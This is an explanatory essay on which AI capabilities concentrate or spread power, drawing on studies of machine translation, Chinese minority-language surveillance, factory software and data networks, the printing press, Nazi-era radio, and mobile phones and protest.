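# Which AI capabilities centralize power and which spread it out

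## What it means for a capability to centralize or spread power

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human judgment, such as translating a letter, recognizing a face or writing a program. People who study AI disagree about whether it concentrates power in a few hands or spreads it more widely. Both sides can cite real cases, sometimes involving the same technology.

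Machine translation is an example. In 2014 eBay introduced its own system for translating item titles, at first between English and Spanish. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found in *Does machine translation affect international trade?* that the system raised exports on the platform by 10.9 percent. In MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, Brynjolfsson compared the gain to making the world 26 percent smaller. A small shop in the United States whose owner spoke no Spanish and couldn't afford a translator could now sell to Latin America.

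In China the same kind of technology serves the state. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes speech-translation software that a Chinese government bureau developed in 2019 and 2020 for seven minority languages. An official praised it at the time for building bridges between cultures. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory in Beijing that works on Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory's declared goal is to build a platform for monitoring and controlling public opinion. The state paid for these systems because companies had little reason to build good ones for such small groups. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion. The evidence, which comes largely from official websites and procurement notices, shows what the state funds and intends,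 but not how many messages officials now read this way. Still, a police force with such a tool could follow a minority's conversations without employing anyone who speaks the language.

### Power, and which way it moves

Power is the ability to decide what happens, or to get others to act, even when they would prefer otherwise. A capability is a kind of task an AI system can do. It centralizes power when it moves decisions, resources or leverage to fewer people or organizations, and spreads power out, or decentralizes it, when it moves them to more.

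Power in this sense is different from prosperity. A shop on eBay may earn more than before and still have less say over the terms on which it trades. Centralizing power is also not always harmful. A national court centralizes power when it takes the power to punish away from local strongmen. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that whether economic centralization becomes a political problem depends less on the centralization itself than on how people hold the powerful to account.

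### Models, agents and compute

An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns text, images or other input into a translation, a prediction or some other output. Most people use an AI system, which combines one or more models with a user interface, content filters and other software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, fill in web forms or hand part of the job to other agents.

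Training a model sets its parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. A company can keep these on its own machines and sell access over the internet, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable computers can download, run and alter. Compute means the chips and data centers needed to train and run models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the American share of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters at 75 percent.

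By mid-2026 more than a billion people used conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations panel. By then the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. Anthropic later reported 74.2 percent, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

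AI systems are less reliable in everyday use than on tests, and Casper and colleagues list doubts about reliability and security among the main reasons organizations hesitate to use agents. They also estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the task. A capability that only a few companies have today may therefore be available to anyone with the hardware within about a year.

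### Four relations of power

"Power concentration" is often discussed as a single quantity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines one such risk as the concentration of power and resources "within certain entities or groups". The experts' comments raise different concerns, including a scenario in which three large AI corporations sell personal data to a government for surveillance, the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 stock index, and the global south's exposure to AI resources held in the north. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that power can collect in companies or in states, but describes the results as "distinct patterns but similar outcomes".

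The outcomes are not very similar. A company with every customer in a market can raise prices but cannot imprison anyone. The stock-market figure is even further from power as defined above, because it measures what investors expect firms to earn. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name two ways economic success can lead to power: large firms can spend more on lobbying, and firms that run search engines or curate news can influence what the public sees.

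*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats people, the state and enterprises as separate actors and adds certain AI systems as a fourth, because such systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement. This division may help a court assign responsibility. It is less useful for working out who gains power over whom, since a bank that lets software decide on loans still owns the software and collects the interest. In most present cases, the parties that matter are people and organizations, and there are four kinds of relation between them.

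Inside an organization, power between superiors and subordinates is a matter of autonomy, or how much a worker, a manager or a local office may decide without asking someone higher up. In the 1980s, headquarters at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to prescribe when each store should mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields, quoted by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, said the store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". In factories, however, information technology and communication technology had opposite effects on who decides, so computers do not always give headquarters more control.

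Power can also shift between large and small organizations that compete or trade with each other. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig connect such changes with information technology, citing research showing that firms investing heavily in it grow larger. The retail figures alone cannot separate the effect of computers from that of chain stores and buyouts, but they show that a market can become more concentrated whether its workers gain or lose autonomy.

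The balance of power between a state and its residents depends partly on what officials can find out, whom they can punish, and how far residents can organize, hide or refuse. Monitoring minority languages affects this balance, and so would a translation app that helps an immigrant read a tax notice and appeal it.

The remaining relation is between the supplier of AI, the company that builds or runs a model, and its users. A supplier can set prices, change the rules or cut off access. Its users may be powerful too, as governments are. According to the United Nations panel, countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards, safeguards and fit with local needs. A government that buys AI from a foreign company can therefore gain power over its residents and also become more dependent on that company.

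The eBay case shows both effects on a small scale. Translation reduced the advantage of exporters who could afford their own translators, spreading power from large sellers to small ones. But because eBay owned the system, a shop that comes to depend on it for customers has more to lose by leaving, which gives the platform more leverage. Both steps are inferences, since the study measured the volume of trade and did not measure bargaining power.

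### Why equal access need not mean equal gain

Suppose every shop in a country gets access to the same AI tool on the same day, and the tool adds one dollar of profit per customer. A shop with a thousand customers gains a thousand dollars, and a chain with ten million gains ten million. If profits were already proportional to customers, each business keeps its old share, so the tool alone does little to change their relative positions. Now suppose each business must also spend 50,000 dollars once to clean up its records and train staff. That is a small fraction of the chain's gain but fifty times the shop's, so only the chain adopts the tool.

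Customers, money and orderly records are complements to a capability, meaning they make it more valuable to whoever holds it. The United Nations panel describes a chain from technology to access, then to adoption, then to economic results. Adoption takes skills, data and changes in how people work. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, but it protected patients' sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat those it identified. The panel also says that AI may narrow the gap between weak and strong workers within a task while widening gaps between firms, between countries, and between capital and labor.

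Some capabilities need more complements than others. Brynjolfsson told MIT News that eBay's translation produced gains quickly because little else had to change, whereas most uses of machine learning first require new business processes and skills. eBay's sellers already had a marketplace with buyers. The state has complements that its residents lack. A resident and a police officer may use the same translation program, but only the officer can obtain other people's messages and make an arrest based on them.

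Brynjolfsson and Hitzig formalize complements in a model of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, each running a cafe, for example. Each location has a physical asset (the cafe and its ovens) and local knowledge, which the manager has and headquarters does not. The cafe is worth nothing without that knowledge. As long as the manager cannot pass the knowledge on, the whole business does better if the manager also owns the cafe, because the manager then benefits from the effort of learning local tastes even after a break with headquarters.

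AI changes the result if it turns the knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy. Headquarters can then hold both complements, and central ownership produces more than local ownership whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which joint direction from the center multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the ordinary return that the manager could obtain alone. With α at zero, any gain from coordination is enough. With α at one half, the formula guarantees the result only once λ passes 2.5, though headquarters may come out ahead sooner, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary.

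The model is about which arrangement produces more, but firms do not always choose the more productive one. By the same logic, local ownership may also become workable where it was not before if headquarters' own know-how becomes easy to send to the branches. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect AI to favor the center overall, with possible exceptions where situations are rare and leave little data, where only someone on the spot can interpret the signs, or where the law requires a human decision.

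### When cooperation was a check

Someone whose work is necessary can refuse it, do it slowly, tell outsiders about it or ask for something in return. Expecting this is often enough to make the person giving orders moderate them. Rulers depend on many such people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this dependence would end if AI that obeys a dictator could perform the key functions of the state.

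A capability that replaces people can centralize power even if it does the job no better than they did. For example, a police force that cannot read a minority's language needs translators. Many of them will come from the community being watched, and some may soften what they translate or warn a relative. With translation software, the police no longer need their cooperation.

Chinese online censorship is partly automated. Automated systems scan posts and delete forbidden material within seconds, but Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people for cultural and political judgment. They expect that need to shrink. The advertisements are good evidence that companies depend on human reviewers, but they don't show that reviewers have used this dependence to protect anyone. Many workers whom AI might replace were never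 a check on their employer in this way, and replacing them changes wages more than it changes who can give which orders.

People can also hand over a task without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate to AI may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A ruler who no longer needs clerks may also come to depend on engineers and a foreign chip supplier, who have leverage of their own.

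### Five questions for each capability

Which way a capability moves power in any one of the four relations depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who can obtain it? A model behind a company's website is available to whomever the company accepts as a customer. An open-weight model is available to anyone with enough compute, which still leaves out many people.

2. Who gains most from it? This is the question about complements, and it can reverse the answer that access alone would suggest.

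3. Whose cooperation does it make unnecessary? It matters whether those people could previously refuse, and whether anyone else can still do so in their place.

4. How easily can others counter it? Censorship systems built on Chinese-language models could not filter posts in Uyghur or Tibetan, so writing in those languages gave some protection from automated deletion. Models that understand the languages take that protection away. What remains is to use code words, to encrypt or to say nothing, and people who fall silent have already lost something.

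5. Who can withdraw it? The supplier of a closed model can cut off a user. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot, and the United Nations panel counts this as an advantage for countries that want independence, while warning that the publisher also cannot see or stop misuse. A hospital that has downloaded such a model is safe from a foreign company's change of policy, and so is a ministry that has downloaded it to read its citizens' mail.

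## How factory software and data networks moved decisions inside firms

A century ago, ambassadors in distant countries could decide even matters of war and peace because consulting the government at home was so difficult. Today they mostly attend events and speak for a foreign ministry that makes the decisions. Nurses, by contrast, now make more decisions because better information lets them diagnose and treat many complaints that used to need a physician. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) compared these two jobs and asked how one wave of technology could leave ambassadors with fewer decisions and nurses with more.

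Bloom and colleagues argue that the wave had two parts. Information technology makes it easier for people to find things out for themselves, which should move decisions down a hierarchy, while communication technology makes it easier to ask someone else, which should move them up. Earlier researchers had mostly counted computers per employee or added up all the equipment a firm owned, which mixes the two. Bloom and colleagues circulated a first version of their study in 2009 and published the final one in *Management Science* in 2014.

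### Knowing or asking

The theory comes from a model that Luis Garicano published in 2000. Work in a firm consists of solving problems, some common and some rare, and the firm produces nothing unless somebody solves them all. Learning to solve a problem takes effort, so it is efficient for workers to learn the common problems, which they meet often, and pass the rest up to a manager, who can use the same rare knowledge to help many workers. In a law firm, junior lawyers prepare the documents and partners step in when a case needs expertise.

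Each additional problem a worker learns to handle raises training costs but saves some of a manager's time. If training becomes cheaper, the firm does better by leaving more problems to workers. It leaves them fewer if asking a manager becomes easier, because training is then less worthwhile.

A made-up example shows how strong the two effects can be. Let z be the share of the job's full range of knowledge that a worker has, from 0 to 1. Let a be the cost of learning all of it, h the manager's time it takes to deal with a worker's problems if the worker passes up every one, and 1 the cost of a manager's full time. Suppose that a worker with knowledge z leaves a share (1 − z)² of problems unsolved. Someone who knows half the job then handles three quarters of what comes up, because workers learn the common problems first. For each worker, the firm pays

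az + h(1 − z)²

for learning and help together. A little more knowledge costs a and saves 2h(1 − z), so the total is lowest where the two are equal, at

z = 1 − a/(2h)

as long as a is less than 2h. (If learning costs more than that, the worker should learn nothing and ask about everything.)

| | a | h | Worker's knowledge (z) | Problems passed up | Workers per manager | Cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
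| At the start | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 12.5 | 0.32 |
| Learning costs half as much | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4% | 50 | 0.18 |
| Asking costs half as much | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 64% | 6.25 | 0.24 |
| Both cost half as much | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 16% | 25 | 0.16 |

Before any change, a worker passes 16 percent of problems up to a manager and takes up 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 of the manager's time, so one manager can serve 12.5 workers. Every change in the table saves the firm money, but easier learning leaves workers asking about one problem in 25, while easier asking leaves them asking about nearly two in three. If a and h both fall by half, workers decide the same share of problems as before, because z depends only on the ratio of a to h. A desktop computer, which helps people both look things up and send messages, may therefore change little about who decides.

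Making it easier to ask questions can widen or narrow the span of control, the number of people who report to one manager, because workers ask more questions but each one takes less time. In the table, the extra questions outweigh the time saved on each, so the span falls. Suppose instead that half of the job's knowledge covers 90 percent of problems, spread evenly, and the other half covers the remaining 10 percent. With a at 0.4, the worker should learn exactly the common half whether h is 0.5 or 0.25. Halving the time per question then doesn't change the worker's autonomy, and it lets a manager serve 40 workers instead of 20. Making learning easier for workers, by contrast, always widens the span.

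The same reasoning applies one level up, with a plant manager in the worker's place and corporate headquarters in the manager's. But the model leaves out conflict by assuming that everyone wants the same thing and that superiors only answer questions and never overrule anyone. Only evidence can settle whether a headquarters that no longer needs to answer its plant manager's questions also gives up the right to overrule that manager's decisions.

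### A thousand factory interviews

In the summer of 2006, 51 interviewers telephoned plant managers at more than 4,000 manufacturing firms in Europe, the United States and Asia. The managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about how well each firm was doing. Bloom and colleagues could match 950 of the firms, which accounted for 1,000 interviews, to separate records of the technology they used. These 950 firms were in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and the median one had 350 employees.

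Interviewers asked four questions to measure the plant manager's autonomy from headquarters: how much the plant could invest without prior authorization, what agreement it needed to hire a permanent shop-floor worker, who decided on new products, and who ran sales and marketing. The interviewers had instructions to probe beyond the official answer. If a manager said that hiring was the plant's decision but needed a sign-off from headquarters, they asked how often headquarters gave it. If a manager claimed to have no investment budget, they asked about buying a new computer.

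To measure workers' autonomy, the interviewers asked the same plant managers whether managers or workers set the pace of work and allocated tasks, on a scale from "all managers" to "all workers". A plant counted as giving its workers autonomy only if workers mostly decided both, and just 7.6 percent of plants met that standard. The interviewers also asked how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

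Bloom and colleagues selected three technologies recorded in workplace surveys by Harte-Hanks, a marketing company that sells the results to computer makers such as IBM and Cisco.

Enterprise resource planning software brings a company's data on production, orders, inventory, staff and finance into one system. If a fire shuts down a filter supplier, the manager of an exhaust factory can see which customers' orders are at risk, move the remaining filters to the urgent ones and look up another supplier, all without calling headquarters.

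Computer-assisted design and manufacturing software does something similar on the shop floor. Engineers used to design a new part, build a prototype and supervise the first production run. With the software, the production team can do much of this itself.

The study used a data network (an intranet) that connects a company's sites over leased lines as its measure of communication technology. Before such networks, a plant shared documents with headquarters by fax or mail, so headquarters had to leave daily decisions to the plant. With a network, experienced managers at headquarters can spot signs of a production problem and send instructions quickly.

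### What the interviews showed

The estimates below compare firms that have a technology throughout with firms that don't have it at all, after adjusting for country, industry, firm size, workforce education and the number of computers.

| | Plant manager's autonomy | Chance that workers set pace and tasks | People reporting to the plant manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | +0.19 standard deviations | | |
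| Design and manufacturing software | | +10 percentage points | +28% |
| Data network | −0.19 standard deviations | −4 percentage points (not significant) | −2% (not significant) |

All the estimates have the signs the theory predicts. A shift of 0.19 standard deviations would move a plant manager from the middle of the autonomy ranking to about the 57th percentile, a noticeable but modest change. Computers per employee had no detectable effect on autonomy, as one would expect if computers make it easier both to know things and to ask others. The effects of planning software and networks almost exactly offset each other, so these estimates imply that a firm that installed both would leave its plant managers about as autonomous as before. Someone who looked only at the firm's total technology spending would wrongly conclude that technology had no effect.

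The evidence on plant managers is much firmer than the evidence on shop-floor workers. Design and manufacturing software was rare, with an average presence of 3 percent across 614 firms, equivalent to about 18 firms having it throughout. A few unusual factories could therefore account for its apparent effect on workers. The effect of networks on workers is also uncertain. It is negative in every version Bloom and colleagues tried, but usually borderline or just short of statistically significant.

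The same study also found that firms with planning software were 12 percentage points more likely to run more than one plant. This fits its model, in which headquarters can oversee more plants if each needs less help, but firms with many plants may also have more reason to buy such software. Planning software may therefore spread power within a firm, by letting plant managers hire and invest, while concentrating power in larger firms whose owners control more factories than before.

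### Did the technology cause it?

Bloom and colleagues observed each firm's organization at roughly one point in time. They compared firms that had planning software with firms that didn't, rather than following the same firms before and after they installed it. Companies that already trusted their plant managers may have bought the software for them.

Factory software goes with more autonomy and data networks with less, which makes some such explanations less likely. If modern, well-run firms simply delegated more and also bought more of every technology, networks would go with more autonomy too. The opposite results also count against some rival theories. If the technologies mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, both should free plant managers from headquarters. If they mainly helped headquarters monitor its managers, both should tighten control. Bloom and colleagues also checked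 whether bonus pay could explain the pattern, since better measurement of a manager's results can make it safer to delegate, and their estimates hardly changed.

For a more direct test, they used two instruments, which are factors that affect how likely firms are to adopt a technology but don't otherwise affect who makes decisions.

The instrument for planning software was distance from Walldorf, Germany, where SAP, which became the leading seller of such software, was founded in 1972. Firms near the birthplace of an invention often adopt it sooner. Among 161 firms in continental Europe, those farther from Walldorf were less likely to have planning software, and their plant managers had less autonomy. Distance predicted the use of SAP's product but not its competitors', and it did not predict data networks, computers, education or firm size. This makes it harder to argue that Walldorf just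 happens to be in a part of Europe where firms delegate.

To estimate the effect of data networks, the study used the price of leased lines, which differed between countries because some former state monopolies could still set prices freely. Countries also differ in many other ways, so the study tested whether high prices mattered more in industries that rely heavily on networks. In those industries, high prices were associated with fewer networks and more autonomy for plant managers.

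Both instruments give effects in the predicted direction, but the effects are suspiciously large. With the instruments, planning software raises the plant manager's autonomy by 1.9 standard deviations, about ten times the simple estimate, and a network lowers it by 2.8. Bloom and colleagues suggest that errors in the technology records had hidden part of the effect, or that firms with very independent plants find it hard to agree on a common software system. Another explanation is that the instruments are weak, which can badly inflate estimates. By a common rule of thumb, the F-statistic should be at least 10 when an instrument is used to predict adoption, and their published coefficients imply about 5 for distance and 3 for prices. Bloom and colleagues write that this step is "less powerful than we would like". The instruments add some support for the direction of the effects, but I would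 put no weight on their size.

### What headquarters can see

The theory also depends on classifying each technology correctly. Planning software might inform the plant manager, or it might equally carry orders from above. To check, Bloom and colleagues had questions added to a 2008 survey of IT managers at 431 German and Polish manufacturers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the IT managers gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that the software gave top management more and better information, and 2.8 to the statement that it sped up the communication of information and directives from the top to employees. The answers about middle managers were similar.

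The software therefore mainly gives managers information, and the IT managers saw no significant difference between what it did for middle managers and what it did for top managers. In Garicano's model, better-informed superiors do not move decisions up, because the manager above already knows how to solve every problem and better information can only reduce the need to ask. But managers at real headquarters often don't know what is going on in the plant, which is a large part of why they delegate. Software that gives them this information could move decisions up.

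Predictive analytics, software that forecasts demand, staffing needs or defects from a plant's past data, seems to have had a similar effect. The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor* describes research by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian on more than 25,000 American plants in 2010 and 2015. Where plants used more predictive analytics, headquarters had taken more control of hiring, promotion, pay, advertising, pricing and new products, and the plants needed fewer managers. Bloom and colleagues had asked about much the same decisions. Labro attributes the shift to the data acting as "a substitute for the private informational advantage of the plant manager", so that headquarters no longer needs someone at the plant to say how many people to hire or what will sell.

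This is also a correlation, and companies that want central control may be the most likely to buy forecasting tools. Still, the sample is about 25 times larger than the 2006 one, and the result goes against the simple rule that information technology decentralizes. The rule could still hold if predictive analytics counted as a communication technology, since it turns a plant's circumstances into numbers that are easy to send elsewhere. But the rule can't predict anything if technologies are classified by which way decisions moved.

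A better rule is that a tool tends to shift decisions toward the people whose knowledge it improves. The plant manager with the missing filters gained freedom to act because planning software could supply the knowledge the manager lacked. In Labro's research, headquarters had a reason to stop delegating once it could learn about local demand. This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of cafe managers and their local knowledge. By this rule, the same system can centralize decisions or spread them out, and the outcome may depend on who receives which reports.

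The 2006 factory sample is also narrow in other ways. Bloom and colleagues studied medium-sized manufacturers and left out plants whose manager was also the chief executive. Their results do not cover shops, hospitals, government offices or firms with a few dozen employees. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a review by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, concludes that the evidence so far supports the main implications of such models, but it calls that evidence "nascent". The review is also not fully independent, because Garicano built the original model.

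### Which kind of technology is a chatbot?

A chatbot can lower both a and h in the model. It lowers a when an employee asks it how to word a contract, gets a good answer, and so doesn't need to ask a senior colleague. In this use it resembles the nurse's medical information. It lowers h when it condenses forty plant reports into a page for headquarters, or turns one instruction from headquarters into forty versions, one for each plant.

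In the model, a worker who solves a problem without asking counts as autonomous, wherever the answer came from. But if the company has written its own rules into the chatbot, the worker may stop asking the boss and still be doing what the boss decided, like the store managers at Mrs. Fields. A study that only counts questions would then record a loss of independence as a gain.

In theory, the effect can also reverse as the AI improves. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), which extends the same kind of model, describes conditions under which the span of control first widens and then narrows. AI speeds up the tasks workers understand, so at first the firm has them learn more, and they need experts less. Once the AI improves past a certain point, the firm has them learn less, and experts have to step in more often.

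Research on workers has so far tested parts of the mechanism. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 knowledge workers short descriptions of tasks done with or without AI and asked how likely they would be to seek help from a colleague afterward. The workers were less inclined to ask when the task involved AI, especially in brainstorming, and the drop was larger for non-managers than for managers. This is what one would expect if a chatbot makes knowledge easier to acquire. However, the participants were responding to imagined situations, and the questions concerned colleagues in general, while the model concerns asking superiors for help.

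A field experiment suggests the opposite. According to HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), researchers randomly gave some of 316 employees in 42 teams an AI system that drew on their own firm's knowledge. Those who had it became more central in the firm's collaboration networks, and colleagues sought out the specialists more than before. Perhaps the system's access to the firm's knowledge made it easier to find the right person to ask. Both findings could hold if people use a general chatbot instead of asking a colleague, but use a company's own system to find the right colleague. No one seems to have compared the two kinds of system directly.

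Organizations may also take longer than individuals to change how they work. The business school SDA Bocconi cites a 2025 randomized study of 6,000 knowledge workers. In that study, AI cut the time workers spent on email and routine tasks but had weaker effects on coordination and complex decisions, where a shift of power would show.

Many companies are removing managers. Goldman (2026) reports Korn Ferry's finding that about 41 percent of employees said their company had cut layers of management in the past year. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) cites payroll data from 8,500 small American businesses, where the number of workers per manager rose from a little over three in 2019 to nearly six. Part of that rise may well have come before chatbots were common, and companies can also cut managers just to save on salaries.

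A wider span of control also doesn't show who makes the decisions. In the last row of the worked example, where learning and asking both become easier, the number of workers per manager doubles but the workers' autonomy stays the same. To find out what is happening in these companies, someone would have to ask their employees the 2006 questions again, about how much they may spend, whom they may hire, and how often their superiors refuse their requests.

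## How the printing press, radio and mobile internet shifted political power

The theory behind the factory study assumed that everyone in a firm wants the same thing. Rulers and the people they govern often want different things, and a ruler who dislikes the effects of a new technology can ban it, license it or take it over. The printing press, radio, mobile phones and mobile internet reached some places well before others, which has let economists compare politics in places with and without them.

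### The press and the Reformation

Johann Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in the German city of Mainz around 1450. The price of books then fell by about 85 percent, partly because paper and ink also improved. By 1500 printers had produced nearly eight million books, and 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press.

The Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers. It ordered papal decrees, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which were certificates promising relief from punishment for sins. An observer in 1500 could reasonably have concluded that printing strengthened the Church.

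In 1517 Martin Luther published his objections to the Church's teaching and conduct, which set off the Protestant Reformation. By 1520 his publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers' pamphlets, usually about eight pages long, were cheap and easy to hide, and literate people read them aloud to those who couldn't read. Transport was expensive and there was no copyright law, so pamphlets spread mainly when printers in other towns reprinted them. This made them easier to get in or near a town with a press.

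Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether European cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. In a simple comparison, cities with a press converted somewhat less often, but large cities and cities with a bishop tended both to attract printers and to stay Catholic. An earlier version of the study, Rubin (2012), adjusts for these and other differences, including distance to Luther's base in Wittenberg. After the adjustment, cities with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600, with no clear difference in 1530.

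Rubin then used distance from Mainz as an instrument, as Bloom and colleagues did with distance from Walldorf. The first printers were mostly Gutenberg's apprentices or business partners, and the mix of metals for casting type was a trade secret, so printing spread from Mainz in rough circles. Using this method, Rubin estimated that a press raised the chance that a city was Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600.

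The main reason for doubt is that the two methods give different estimates, especially for 1530, when the simpler method finds no effect. Rubin argues that presses went where the Church was strong, which hides much of their effect in an ordinary comparison. That is plausible, and distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had a bishop or political independence before printing. But when Rubin tried another statistical method with the same instrument, the results were weaker, and the estimate for 1600 was negative, though not statistically significant. The evidence that presses helped the Reformation at the start is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

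During the Reformation, religious authority in Europe spread from one international church to many local governments, but within a Protestant territory the ruler could end up with more power over residents than before. In cities such as Strasbourg and Ulm, the city council brought in Protestant preachers. Once a town had converted, its authorities generally ended the priests' privileges and seized or destroyed the Church's wealth. Many princes welcomed the reformers because they wanted a stronger position against the Church.

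Rulers and churches tried to regain control of what people read. In 1521 the Holy Roman Emperor, Charles V, banned Luther's writings. In 1557 the English crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a near-monopoly on printing and the right to search for illegal presses. Two years later the pope issued an index of forbidden books.

A book ban is easier to enforce when there are few printers. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) describes research on more than 190 cities and towns in central Europe, 55 of which had printing before 1517. Cities with more printing firms just before the Reformation later printed more Protestant works, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each city had printed before and what kinds of works. One likely reason is that a reformer turned away by one printer could go to a competitor. Cities with many printers may also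 have been freer in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a change in licensing rules would give, but it may help explain why the English crown wanted a single guild in charge of printing.

### German radio before and after January 1933

A radio station reaches all its listeners at once, including those who cannot read, but only someone with a transmitter can broadcast. Around 1930 the German government began broadcasting political news favorable to itself. The Nazi party's share of the vote was then rising fast, from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in 1930 and 37.3 percent in July 1932.

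*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without access to radio. During the democratic period, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with access. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, the stations began broadcasting for the Nazis. In the campaign for the March 5 election, the last competitive one, access to radio increased support for the party.

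Areas with good radio reception may have differed from the rest of Germany in other ways that affected voting. If they had more city dwellers, and city dwellers disliked the Nazis, Nazi support would have grown more slowly there even without any broadcasts. But those areas should then have continued to resist in March 1933. Instead, the link between reception and Nazi support reversed within five weeks, with largely the same listeners, which is hard to explain by any lasting difference between places. Other changes in those weeks could still have contributed. The Nazis were also arresting and beating their opponents, and if they did so more in areas with radio, the violence would account for some of the apparent effect of the broadcasts.

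The broadcasts had limited influence in both periods. Government news slowed the Nazis' growth but did not stop it. Adena and colleagues also found that, after the Nazis had consolidated their rule, Nazi radio propaganda encouraged Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities but backfired in places where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

Both before and after January 1933, radio let a few people address millions who could not answer. Before that date, those few worked for ministers whom parliament could vote out of office, and their broadcasts gave some protection to a system that divided power. Afterward, they worked for a party that was about to abolish elections. The number of people who controlled radio hardly changed, but its effect on the rest of the political system reversed, so on this evidence it would be too simple to call radio either centralizing or neutral.

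The case also shows that if a democratic government is given control of a channel to defend democracy, a later government can use that control to attack it. Hitler took over a network of stations and an audience that the republic had already built.

### Phones and protest in Africa

Mobile phones let ordinary people send messages as well as receive them. Between 1998 and 2012, mobile phones spread quickly through Africa, where few people had ever had a landline. The second-generation (2G) networks worked well for calls and texts but were barely usable for the internet. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) examined whether places with a phone signal had more protests.

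They combined maps of phone coverage with the locations of protests, most of which were identified by software that scans news reports. The maps were detailed enough to compare small areas within the same country. They also used lightning as an instrument for phone coverage, since lightning damages phone equipment and companies expanded coverage more slowly in areas with frequent strikes. Before phones arrived, areas with more lightning had neither more nor fewer protests than others, which makes it more credible that lightning affected protest only through phones.

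Mobile phone coverage increased protests only when the economy was doing badly. When a country's economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on which count of protests was used. Manacorda and Tesei explain in a summary for Microeconomic Insights that people have more to protest about in a recession and less to lose by taking time off to do it. The effect of coverage was larger in nondemocratic countries and where the state controlled newspapers and broadcasters.

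Phones could encourage protest by helping people learn about bad conditions or learn that others were going to protest. The second matters because protesting is much safer in a crowd of ten thousand than in a crowd of ten. Manacorda and Tesei attribute about half of the effect to each, based on surveys that asked people whether they had protested.

Journalists are more likely to hear about protests in places with phones, which can bias counts based on news reports. Those surveys help address this problem, because the results were similar when people reported their own participation. A larger limitation is that the study only measures how often people tried to gain power by protesting, and these attempts can fail because governments can ignore protesters or shoot them.

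### Mobile internet, with and without censorship

The next generation of networks, 3G, let people browse the web and share video from a phone. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) matched the expansion of 3G to surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Over that decade, 39 percent of the population in an average region gained access. That increase in access reduced the share of people with confidence in their national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent, and raised the share who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 percent.

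The study compares regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. Confidence did not start to fall before the network arrived, and using lightning strikes as an instrument here too gave a similar answer. A general rise in pessimism did not explain the fall either. Mobile internet had no effect on people's confidence in the local police, whose work they could already see for themselves, and changes in general life satisfaction did not account for the result.

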